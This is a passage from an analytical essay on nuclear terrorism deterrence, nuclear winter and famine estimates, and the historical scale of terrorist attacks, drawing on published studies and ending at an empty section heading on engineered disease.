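Most critics accept that a deliberate transfer is unlikely. In *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation mainly objects that Lieber and Press disproved a far-fetched scenario, since terrorists are more likely to steal material and build a crude bomb themselves. The world then held about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the Center singled out Russia and Pakistan for poor security. Leah raises the possibility of a renegade individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. Threatening a government can help prevent thefts it does not know about only by giving it a reason to guard its stocks better beforehand.

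Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser, announced in February 2008 that the United States would hold responsible anyone who might "enable or facilitate" terrorists in getting weapons of mass destruction. The Washington Examiner's *The New Deterrence* welcomed the policy as a major step forward. Davis and Jenkins had gone further in 2002, urging Washington to threaten any state that merely tolerated such terrorists and to announce that it would accept a lower standard of evidence. A Hoover Institution essay similarly argues for retaliating against "willful inaction" in the face of a catastrophic threat.

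These threats are hard to believe when the careless state has nuclear weapons of its own. The United States would be very unlikely to attack Russia over uranium that a Russian guard had sold. The threats may also discourage governments from reporting thefts, because a government that expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet. A government that discovers a theft should warn everyone at once, since a quick search is the best chance of getting the material back.

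Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, separately considers how to discourage governments from handing over weapons and how to encourage them to improve security against accidental transfers. Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* examines the hard cases country by country and calls Pakistan the most dangerous. The Wilson Center, which published the book, summarises the central problem as a tension between punishment and denial. Too much emphasis on punishing a state can make it less willing to help secure its nuclear material. Litwak thinks policymakers can manage this tension but not remove it. He recommends negotiating limits on the North Korean and Pakistani arsenals, modelled on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and improving security for the weapons and material in them. The United States left the Iran agreement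 in 2018, which probably made such limits harder to negotiate.

Nuclear forensics might help to identify the source of stolen material. The isotopes in a bomb's fuel can point to the reactor, enrichment plant or mine it came from, but scientists need samples from those places for comparison, and the American collection has gaps. Lieber and Press say that forensics gets too much attention in the Washington debate, and that investigators would mostly rely on intercepted calls, informers, computer surveillance and tips from allies, as they do after other attacks.

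That is a fair answer for a deliberate transfer, where a government and a group have dealt with each other for years and left traces. It is weaker for theft, where the group may have no connection to the country whose uranium it used. Forensics could then identify the country without showing whether anyone there meant to supply the bomb. The standard of proof would also have to be very high. Leah expects the United States to respond devastatingly, though not necessarily with nuclear weapons. A president would want more than circumstantial evidence before ordering that, especially since American intelligence agencies were confident but wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

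The group itself may have reasons for restraint. Leah asks why terrorists would want an attack so large that their sponsors might be destroyed in retaliation. This question applies to a group like Hezbollah, which depends on Iran, but hardly to one with no sponsor.

### Recent assessments

Twenty years after the 2002 strategy, researchers had mostly stopped arguing about whether deterrence applies to terrorism and turned to which kind applies to whom. NSI (2024), a research company that works for the US government, reviewed four models that differ from the Cold War version:

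- Triadic deterrence is pressure on a host state to restrain a group on its territory.
- Deterrence by delegitimisation disputes the religious or moral case for an attack, much as Davis and Jenkins proposed for would-be martyrs.
- Punishment and denial are the familiar pair, adapted to groups and their supporters.
- Cumulative deterrence, an idea with Israeli roots, relies on repeated blows over many years to convince a group that it cannot win.

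NSI's paper calls for more precision about whether a policy aims at a person, a group or a state, and about what outcome it is supposed to produce. This would clear up a good deal of disagreement over whether deterrence works, since it may fail to stop a bomber from blowing himself up but still keep his group away from nuclear material.

The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which came after most of this literature appeared, was a severe test of cumulative deterrence. Hamas governed Gaza, so Israel knew where to retaliate and Hamas had territory to lose. Israel had struck Hamas repeatedly since 2008, and many Israeli leaders believed that it did not want another war. The attack killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and holding territory that Israel could strike was evidently not enough to deter Hamas. In hindsight, the quiet beforehand also looks like what Trager and Zagorcheva called temporary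 deterrence, which an outside government has few reliable ways to distinguish from lasting deterrence.

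## How a nuclear war could harm the whole world

A nuclear war could kill people in countries that nobody attacked. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight, cool the land and ruin harvests for years. Scientists have called this nuclear winter since the early 1980s, and it is the main reason some estimates of the death toll run into the billions.

The most recent official review of the science is *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested in its defence legislation for 2021. It was written by a committee of the National Academies, a private body that advises the US government. The committee followed a chain of causes: warheads explode, cities burn, soot rises into the stratosphere, less sunlight reaches the ground, the land cools, harvests fail and people go hungry. Uncertainty builds up along the chain. The committee concluded that scientists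 can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how governments would use the weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond.

The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the effects of any particular war. Its assignment also excluded radioactive fallout. This is a large gap, because more than half of the warheads in its biggest scenario explode at or near the ground, where they produce the most local fallout.

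### Arsenals and scenarios

The world had about 12,500 nuclear weapons in 2023, down from 65,000 in 1985. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) puts Russia's stockpile at 5,889 and the American one at 5,244. The National Academies list 500 for China, 290 for France, 225 for the United Kingdom, 170 for Pakistan, 160 for India and 50 for North Korea. Israel, which is not on their list, probably has about 90. Some of these weapons are awaiting dismantlement. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 9,615 deployable warheads in June 2025.

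The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, not counting reserves or shorter-range weapons. It expired in February 2026, but the two countries had already stopped fulfilling all of its provisions, according to the National Academies. It was the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, so either country can now put reserve warheads back on its missiles without breaking an agreement. China, which the treaty never covered, could have 1,000 warheads by 2030.

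The committee proposed four scenarios for other researchers to model. The combined yields below are sums of the committee's rounded figures. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 0.015 megatons.

| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to cities | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large war, United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 815 |
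| Moderate war, United States and China | 400 | 180 | 154 |
| Regional war, India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 3 |
| Single detonation to show resolve | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

For its three wars, the National Academies committee assumed that each country would use roughly half of its available weapons, because some would be in reserve or under repair and the fighting might stop before either side used the rest. It gave no probabilities, and it warned that the real numbers could be more than twice as high or less than half as high. It also assumed that most warheads would hit military targets outside cities, which matters a great deal because cities hold most of the fuel for the fires that could change the climate.

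### How cities would burn

Scientists estimate the soot from a fire by multiplying four quantities: the area burned, the fuel in each square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, and the soot from each kilogram burned. Errors in these quantities also multiply, so if the first three are each set twice too high, the soot estimate will be eight times too high.

A nuclear explosion's flash of heat ignites flammable material, sometimes kilometres away. Its blast wave then starts more fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment, but it can also blow out flames and bury fuel under rubble. The National Academies cite an estimate that rubble may reduce the early fires by 30 to 40 percent in some cases, and say that its effect on later fires is unclear.

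The greatest concern is a firestorm, in which many fires merge under a rising column of hot air that pulls in wind from all sides. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms in the Second World War. Nagasaki's fire covered only about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn. By a standard rule from the 1960s, a firestorm needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, light winds and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. The committee knew of no climate study that had applied this rule. Most of these studies assume that every detonation causes a firestorm.

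Many modern cities might not hold the 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre that a firestorm is thought to need. One survey put American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms on average, with about 13 in residential areas, 24 in commercial ones and 44 in industrial ones. Hamburg had around 150 or more. But older estimates for city centres run from 234 to 625, and the 40-kilogram threshold comes from an estimate for one city, Hiroshima. A city that escapes a firestorm can still have a conflagration, a moving fire driven by the wind. Recent models suggest that some smoke from conflagrations could also reach the stratosphere, though researchers used to assume it stayed too low to matter.

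### The dispute over soot

The height of the smoke matters because rain washes most particles out of the lower atmosphere within about a week. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 7 to 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher.

Most scientists at universities and civilian agencies expect a nuclear war to send a great deal of soot into the stratosphere, while most at the US nuclear weapons laboratories expect much less. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces the split to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan publicised nuclear winter and Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, called him a "propagandizer". Teller argued that nobody could know how much the climate would cool, though he did not deny that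 it might.

In the main recent study on the sceptical side, a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner (2018) simulated both the spread of a city fire and the rise of its smoke. As ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note, the team expected less soot and less severe effects than the university groups did. The critics replied that the team had modelled a lightly built suburb, with far less fuel than a dense South Asian city. In 2019 the team ran the model again with much more fuel, which produced a firestorm but still sent little soot into the stratosphere.

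A Livermore team led by Benjamin Wagman (2020) found that the effect on the global climate depended heavily on the amount of fuel. With 160 kilograms per square metre, all of it burning, the smoke rose high enough to affect the climate. With 10 kilograms, close to the Los Alamos assumption, rain removed the soot and there was no global effect. Most estimates for real cities fall between these figures, so both camps can find support in the study.

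The university side's best evidence comes from wildfires. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 reached the stratosphere and then lifted itself from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months. The National Academies calculated that about 28 percent of the fires' particles reached the stratosphere, although the margin of error was almost as large as the estimate. Several studies have also found that water vapour condensing in the plume releases enough heat to raise it several kilometres, so simulations that assume dry air probably understate how high the smoke rises.

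But sceptics can also draw an argument from wildfire smoke. Only about 2.5 percent of the Australian smoke was black carbon, the component that absorbs sunlight most strongly, and the National Academies report that most of the plume stayed below 22 kilometres and warmed the air around it by less than 4°C. Some nuclear war simulations assume pure black carbon, and one produced local warming of about 80°C. If smoke from cities were more like wildfire smoke, it would not rise as high or last as long as in those simulations. It would still block sunlight, because the other particles scatter light. In one of Wagman's simulations, adding 15 million tonnes of organic particles to 5 million tonnes of black carbon increased the first-year loss of sunlight by about three-quarters.

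Ross thinks institutional interests explain much of the disagreement, since the laboratories benefit from an assertive nuclear policy, and he criticises their scientists for not working with civilian colleagues. Outside researchers have also complained that they cannot easily get the Los Alamos code and data. A small group of people produced most of the university research, and many of the papers rely on the same few climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. The National Academies study also had an interested sponsor, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories.

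None of this shows how high the soot would rise. According to Ross, the committee mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. In 2027, a United Nations scientific panel is due to publish the first UN study of the subject since 1988. For now, severe global cooling after a large attack on cities looks like a serious possibility rather than an established result.

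The dispute also matters for deterrence. Sagan argued that a country which destroyed its enemy in a first strike could still ruin itself by changing the climate. Later researchers called this "self-assured destruction". If he was right, the attacker would almost certainly be punished even if the victim could not fire back. Massive retaliation would also do more harm to the country that retaliates, which might make the threat of it less believable.

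### Lost sunlight and cooling

Scientists agree much more about what happens once the soot is in the stratosphere. The National Academies committee compared recent models and found that each million tonnes of black carbon, up to about 5 million, cuts the sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre. The ground receives roughly 184 watts per square metre on average, so 5 million tonnes would block about 7 percent. Beyond that, each additional tonne blocks less light because it increasingly shades air that is already dark. On the committee's fitted curve, 150 million tonnes, thirty times as much soot, would block about 121 watts per square metre, or two-thirds of the sunlight.

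The models differ on how long the darkness would last. For 5 million tonnes of soot, the lifetime (the time it takes the soot to fall to 37 percent of its starting amount) is two to three years in one model and about eight in another. After five years, less than a fifth of the soot would remain in the first model and more than half in the second. Farmers could face a few bad harvests in the first case and about a decade of them in the second.

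Land would begin to cool within one to three months of a regional war in the northern hemisphere, and the cooling would peak after two to four years. It would be two to four times stronger over land than over the ocean, and strongest in continental interiors. Rainfall would change within about two weeks of the loss of sunlight. Ross cites research finding that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the planet at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. The oceans would take far longer to recover than the air. One study suggests that a very large injection of soot could expand the sea ice enough to keep parts of the planet cold for a century or so, but the committee notes that research on the oceans depends on a single model.

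Members of the committee said at a public briefing that only the larger war scenarios would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to have global effects, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. They said that whether a smaller war would have such effects would depend on the circumstances. A single detonation, whether set off by a state or by terrorists, would not produce a nuclear winter.

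### Harvests and hunger

*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the resulting famine. It uses climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many calories each country would have once its stored food was gone, for six amounts of soot from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. The table gives the number of people who would have no food by the end of the second year if everyone else received just enough to survive.

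| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between the United States and Russia that also destroys cities in Europe, China and Japan. The three wars with 250 warheads differ in the size of the bombs. In the largest war, calories from the main crops fall by about 90 percent within three or four years. Xia and colleagues found that fishing and livestock could not make up for the loss in most countries.

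These figures rest on pessimistic assumptions about both the war and the response. Xia and colleagues assumed that all food trade between countries stops, that people eat half of the grain that would otherwise feed animals, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops on a large scale or anyone develop new foods. Rivers and colleagues (2024) assumed instead that trade continued and countries adapted quickly, and concluded that most and perhaps all of the famine deaths were preventable. That seems too hopeful, because several countries banned rice exports in 2007 and 2008 over a far smaller shortage, and a nuclear war would give governments a much stronger reason to keep their food. Xia and colleagues also left out some likely causes of hunger, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

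The number of warheads on cities may matter even more. Xia and colleagues assumed that 4,400 hit cities in the largest war, while the National Academies committee put only 400 in or near them. If soot rises in proportion to the explosive yield used on cities, the committee's large scenario would produce about 30 million tonnes, not 150 million. According to the table, that would leave between 1.4 and 2.1 billion people without food. The committee's regional scenario would produce about 1.3 million tonnes, close to the weight of the smoke that the Australian fires put into the stratosphere, although the soot would probably be blacker. These estimates are very rough because some cities hold far more fuel than others. They suggest that a war aimed mainly at military targets could still cause a terrible famine, but with a toll much lower than the headline figure of 5 billion.

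The headline figure of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan also calls for caution, because deaths reach that level only if the two countries use at least 250 warheads of 100 kilotons each on cities. They have about 330 warheads in total, and the committee assumed a yield of 20 kilotons.

### Ultraviolet radiation

Soot in the stratosphere would also damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Xu and colleagues used existing simulations to estimate how this would affect skin cancer deaths. After a regional war with 5 million tonnes of soot, they expect 5,300 to 9,800 more deaths within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over a century. After a global war with 150 million tonnes, they expect about 8,500 fewer deaths in the first 15 years, because the soot would block so much ultraviolet radiation. They used population figures from the year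 2000, did not subtract people killed by the war or by famine, and assumed that people would spend as much time outdoors as before.

These numbers are far smaller than the famine estimates. Damage to crops and wildlife could do more harm, but Xu and colleagues did not estimate it. Six to ten years after the global war, when the soot would be clearing and farmers might be hoping to recover, the ultraviolet index in the tropics would exceed 35. The World Health Organization calls an index above 11 extreme.

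### Billions of deaths, collapse and extinction

People who call nuclear war an existential risk may mean that it could kill billions of people, collapse civilisation, or cause human extinction. A full-scale war could plausibly kill billions without causing collapse or extinction.

A nuclear war would kill billions only if many cities burned, a large amount of soot reached the stratosphere, and trade and adaptation fell well short of preventing famine. All of this could happen in a full-scale war, but none of it is certain. Even the smallest war in Xia and colleagues' table would directly kill more than 10 million people, the United Nations paper's threshold for a global catastrophe. Passing the stricter threshold of about 2 billion deaths would probably require famine. The dispute over soot therefore affects estimates of how bad a nuclear war would be, but such a war could do far more harm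 than any terrorist attack so far, whichever side is right.

It is harder to say whether civilisation would collapse, partly because people use "collapse" for anything from the fall of several governments to the loss of industry everywhere. The countries at war could lose their governments, power grids and ports within days, which would be an existential threat to those states in the ordinary political sense. Other countries depend on them for fuel, medicines, fertiliser and spare parts. The National Academies warn that failures could spread through supply chains, finance and communications, but add that global connections could help countries recover.

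The main argument against a worldwide collapse is that much of the southern hemisphere would probably escape attack and would cool less. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that the right mix of frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand's whole population if all its foreign trade ended, but the country does not currently grow enough of them. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that balanced diets would be possible after 150 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere, if people could produce and distribute unusual foods such as seaweed on a large scale. Both studies show what is physically possible, but they cannot show that frightened governments would manage it.

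Even a worldwide collapse would be an existential risk in Bostrom and Ord's wider sense only if the survivors could never rebuild. Rebuilding would be harder than industrialising was the first time, because people have already used much of the easily reached coal and oil. But the survivors would have books, tools and a lot of scrap metal, and would know what was possible. A very long collapse seems more likely than a permanent one, though nobody has good evidence either way.

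Even in Xia and colleagues' worst case, more than a billion people would have enough food to survive. For humanity to fall to 5,000 people, the threshold some researchers use for extinction, more than 99.999 percent of those survivors would then have to die without the population recovering, in places as different as Argentina, New Zealand and the Pacific islands. The eruption of the Toba volcano about 74,000 years ago also offers some reassurance. Scientists once thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say more recent evidence makes this unlikely. People then had no agriculture, stored grain or science, although they also did not depend on farms and trade as most people do now.

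The argument that nuclear war could cause extinction depends mostly on what the models leave out. Most simulations stop after 15 or 20 years, so they provide little evidence about a longer cold period. There is also little research on how ecosystems would respond to sudden cooling, so nobody can dismiss Willis and colleagues' warning about ecological damage. A weakened population might also face a second disaster, such as a pandemic or another war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider this the more serious danger. They think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

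On the evidence, a full-scale nuclear war seems unlikely to cause human extinction, but nobody can rule it out, which makes such a war an existential risk in the strict sense of the 2022 Act. People who argue for preventing nuclear war do not need to claim that extinction is likely, since the deaths of hundreds of millions of people would be reason enough.

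## How much harm a terrorist attack could do

No terrorist attack has killed more than a few thousand people, which is the main reason for calling terrorism a bounded threat. But that record doesn't rule out new kinds of attack, and two could kill more: a nuclear explosion in a city and the release of an engineered contagious disease.

### The record of attacks

The attacks of September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and the Hamas-led attack of October 2023 killed about 1,200. In June 2014 Islamic State shot between 1,000 and 1,700 captured Iraqi cadets near Tikrit, which could count as terrorism or a wartime massacre. Death tolls drop quickly after these three. The bombing of an Air India flight in 1985 killed 329 people, and gunmen from an Islamic State affiliate killed 145 at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024.

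The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* counts 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, the lowest total since its figures began in 2007 and down from a peak of 10,882 in 2015. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people. At the 2025 rate, terrorists would take almost 5,000 years to kill 27 million people, the number who would die directly in the smallest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled.

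Only about 1 percent of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict, and Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo accounted for nearly 70 percent. In such places it is often hard to separate terrorism from war. Mueller and Stewart argued in *Hardly Existential* (2010) that people in rich countries mostly worry about sporadic attacks at home, so the paper used tallies of killings by Muslim extremists outside war zones. After 2001, these came to 200 to 300 deaths a year. *The Global Jihadi Terror Threat in September 2024*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point (2024), puts the jihadist threat outside conflict zones after about 2017 at its lowest since the 1990s.

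The recent fall may not last. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, jihadists in parts of Africa are killing fewer civilians partly because they now hold territory and want local support. The institute expects terrorism to rise again after two events in February 2026, the outbreak of war between Pakistan and Afghanistan and the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Deaths from terrorism in Western countries nearly quadrupled in 2025, but only to 57.

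Low death tolls might also reflect good police work rather than weak terrorists. To test this, Mueller and Stewart estimated that about 1,500 people would have died if every plot that American authorities said they had foiled between 2001 and 2007 had succeeded. That is about half the toll of the September 2001 attacks. The estimate leaves out plots that security measures deterred, but it suggests that the police were not preventing a series of far larger attacks.

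Attackers with guns and bombs can kill only the people they reach before the victims escape or the police arrive. The hijackers of 2001 killed so many because they used airliners loaded with fuel to bring down two crowded towers. Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, hoped to topple one tower onto the other and kill 40,000 people, but he killed six. A conventional attack that killed tens of thousands is therefore imaginable, but it would need an exceptional target and a lot of luck.

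### The 2024 warning and the base rates

In *The Terrorism Warning Lights Are Blinking Red Again* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024), Graham Allison and Michael Morell warned that the United States faced a serious threat of attack in the months ahead. Allison is a Harvard political scientist who served in the Pentagon, and Morell was President Bush's CIA briefer in September 2001. They cited FBI director Christopher Wray's statement to Congress that the threat from foreign terrorists had risen sharply since October 2023. Deaths from terrorism worldwide had increased by 22 percent in a year, and American agents had recently broken up several plots.

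Allison and Morell also recalled that George Tenet, the CIA's director, had testified publicly about al-Qaida at least ten times before September 2001. They conceded that many later warnings had not been followed by attacks, but thought complacency was more dangerous than alarmism.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published two replies. One reviewed the false alarms. For example, after years of searching for the thousands of al-Qaida operatives officials had believed were in the United States, the FBI had found no cells. Over the two decades after 2001, Islamist extremists carried out or planned about 125 attacks on the country, which killed about 100 people.

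The other Cato Institute reply criticized Allison and Morell for ignoring the base rate, meaning how often such attacks have happened in the past. Between 1975 and 2023, foreign-born terrorists killed 3,046 people on American soil, about 98 percent of them on September 11, 2001. Since the start of 2002, they have killed an average of two people a year. The reply also said that the worldwide rise in deaths Allison and Morell cited came entirely from war zones, and that some of the plots they mentioned were little more than conversations with FBI informants.

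Base rates are a poor guide to the worst terrorist attack, even though they predict ordinary attacks well. By the same count, foreign-born terrorists had killed fewer than one person a year in the United States before 2001. An analyst who relied on that average in August 2001, a month before the September 11 attacks, would have expected almost no deaths.

Within seven months of the warning, on 1 January 2025, a man inspired by Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. Tighter control of the southern border, one of the measures Allison and Morell had urged, would not have stopped him, because he was an American-born army veteran. The death toll was much closer to what one would expect from the Cato replies.

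### One nuclear explosion in a city

According to the National Academies, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security in 2007 to model nuclear explosions of 0.1, 1 and 10 kilotons in the American cities it considered most at risk. A kiloton is a thousandth of a megaton. Most official planning uses a 10-kiloton explosion, about two-thirds as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The best-known official study is *Key Response Planning Factors for the Aftermath of Nuclear Terrorism* (2011), which Brooke Buddemeier and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory wrote for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It models a 10-kiloton bomb exploding a few blocks north of the White House. News reports put the toll at about 45,000 dead and 323,000 injured. According to an Associated Press story reproduced by the Council for a Livable World, the bomb would devastate everything for about half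 a mile in each direction, but most people farther away could survive. A circle of that size covers a little over 1 percent of Washington's land.

Many of those farther away would be at risk from fallout. The Federation of American Scientists' *Preparing for the Aftermath of Nuclear Terrorism* quotes the study's estimate that sheltering in existing buildings would prevent 98 percent of potential cases of acute radiation sickness. Hospitals could not cope even if people took shelter. Security Magazine's *Security and Life Safety Among Plans to Combat a Nuclear Terror Strike* (2011) describes a medical plan for the Washington area in which 930,000 people seek care and more than 70,000 need a hospital bed, although the city had only 3,600 beds.

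Estimates for Manhattan are about ten times as high. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, and two co-authors calculated that a 10-kiloton bomb at Grand Central Station on a working day could kill half a million people and do about $1 trillion in direct damage. Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, gave the same death toll for Times Square at noon, assuming that everyone within half a mile would die. Much of the difference from the Washington study comes from how many people are near the bomb.

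The harm would also depend on the bomb's yield. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a 1-kiloton explosion would devastate about a fifth of the area that a 10-kiloton one would. A group building its first bomb could easily get a smaller explosion than it planned, or none.

Half a million deaths would be more than 160 times the toll of the September 2001 attacks, but about 0.15 percent of the American population. It would be far below 10 million deaths, the lower threshold for a global catastrophe. The economic harm could spread much further. Allison cites a RAND estimate that a nuclear explosion at the port of Long Beach would cause more than $3 trillion in immediate indirect costs worldwide. He also cites a warning from Kofi Annan, then the United Nations Secretary-General, that such an attack would push tens of millions of people into dire poverty.

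"It's not a Cold War scenario," the retired Air Force colonel Randy Larsen told the Associated Press (2012). That is right for a country as large as the United States, but a small state with one major city might not recover as a state. The same bomb could therefore be an existential threat to Singapore.

A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, is a much smaller danger. It might force people out of a district for years, but the explosion itself would probably cause most of the immediate deaths.

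### Allison's forecast and Mueller's hurdles

In 2004 Allison wrote that, "on the current path", a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the coming decade was more likely than not. In 2009 he wrote that if governments did no more and no less than they were doing, the odds of terrorists devastating one of the world's great cities within a decade were better than even. The later claim covers more cities, so it is easier to satisfy.

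Allison's case rested on motive and opportunity. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty and met Pakistani nuclear scientists. Governments had reported 18 cases of trafficking in highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and Allison says none of the seized material had been reported missing. In 2005 the CIA's director told the Senate he could not account for some of Russia's material.

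Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, argued that a terrorist group was extremely unlikely to succeed in an atomic attack because it would have to overcome about 20 hurdles in a row, which he described again in a later chapter for the Cato Institute. The group would have to obtain enough uranium, corrupt insiders without being betrayed by them, and get the material out of the country. It would then have to recruit skilled people, keep them and their workshop secret for months, and finally smuggle a heavy device into the target country and hope that it worked.

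If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing all of them is the product of the chances of clearing each one, as in Wohlstetter's analysis of American bombers. For simplicity, the table uses the same odds for every hurdle.

| Chance of clearing each hurdle | Chance of clearing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 in 5 | 1 in 87 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 8 |

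Mueller's critics attribute two estimates to him, "worse than one in a million" and one in three billion, which match the first two rows of the table. The table also shows that the method does little to narrow down the probability, because nobody knows whether a capable group would have a 50 or an 80 percent chance of clearing a typical hurdle, and that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 12,000.

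The bigger problem is the assumption that the steps are independent. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance that a group completes a step after completing all the earlier ones. A group that has stolen enough uranium without anyone noticing probably has money, discipline and good contacts, which would also help it with later steps.

Suppose that one group in 100 has a 90 percent chance at each of 20 hurdles, and the other 99 have a 40 percent chance. A group picked at random then has about a 1 in 820 chance of clearing them all, and almost all of that chance comes from the possibility of picking the capable group. Using the average chance of 40.5 percent at every hurdle instead gives about 1 in 71 million, which understates the chance of success by a factor of more than 80,000. Clearing one hurdle can also make every later one harder, because police who notice a theft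 will start hunting the thieves.

Allison also objected that some of Mueller's steps would have to be complete before a group tried to get material, and that others, such as having a skilled team waiting in the target country, were unnecessary. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, add that terrorists adapt. A group that meets an obstacle may try another route, and a fixed chain of probabilities, with a known failure rate at each step, does not account for this.

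Downes and Hobbs are equally critical of higher estimates. Bunn used a similar model to estimate a 29 percent chance of nuclear terrorism within ten years. He assumed that a group trying to buy nuclear material on the black market had a 20 percent chance of success, based on two groups, al-Qaida and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which had succeeded. Published estimates of the annual risk differ by a factor of about a billion, and Downes and Hobbs conclude that no number is meaningful. They would still use the models to find out where experts disagree.

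Experts disagree about how hard it is to build a bomb. Allison cites American weapons designers who thought it easy for anyone with the material. Mueller cites two senior Swiss physicists who thought that a group without a state's help could hardly do it. Both sides treat getting the material as a critical obstacle. Mueller says that known thefts add up to far less than a bomb would need and that the thieves had no buyers lined up. Bunn and Wier (2005), in *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, describe at least one would-be buyer, a Russian businessman who offered $750,000 for stolen weapon-grade plutonium.

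Mueller's evidence about terrorists' intentions has proved more reliable than his calculations. A computer recovered from al-Qaida indicated that the group had set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, apparently for crude chemical and perhaps some biological work. Bin Laden's public statements suggested much more interest in these weapons than his spending did.

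No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon in the 22 years since Allison's forecast. He had made a similar forecast in 1995 about the years before 2000. Both were conditional on governments failing to act, but governments held four summits on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016, spent billions of dollars and reduced their use of highly enriched uranium. Allison can therefore say that his warning helped to prevent an attack, but the condition also makes his forecast nearly impossible to test.

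Some forecasts were specific enough to check. Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in 2007 that there was a 20 percent chance each year of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city. At that rate, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without one would have been just over 1 percent. Twenty-two years without such an explosion are good evidence against an annual risk above about 13 percent, but they are too few to show whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

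### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other terrorist group to having the means for mass killing. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. The cult had scientists, its own laboratories and, by Allison's account, $1 billion in the bank. Japanese police were reluctant to investigate it because it was a registered religious organisation. It also explored nuclear weapons, and bought a sheep station in Western Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

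The cult had the most success with the nerve agent sarin. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital, and an earlier attack in Matsumoto killed eight. Aum spent about $30 million on its sarin programme. The September 2001 plot, which used no special weapons, cost al-Qaida less than half a million dollars and killed more than a hundred times as many people.

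Aum's biological programme failed. A member with graduate training in biology led it, and the cult tried several times between 1990 and 1995 to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, it killed nobody. The group chose people for loyalty, worked in secret and could not ask outsiders why its experiments went wrong. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, found that written knowledge had been no substitute for practical skill.

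Danzig and colleagues compared living with groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most chambers, but not all, are empty. Aum made elementary mistakes, and a more patient group might learn from them. Aum also rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, so the death toll does not show the most harm it could have done.

### Why engineered disease is different

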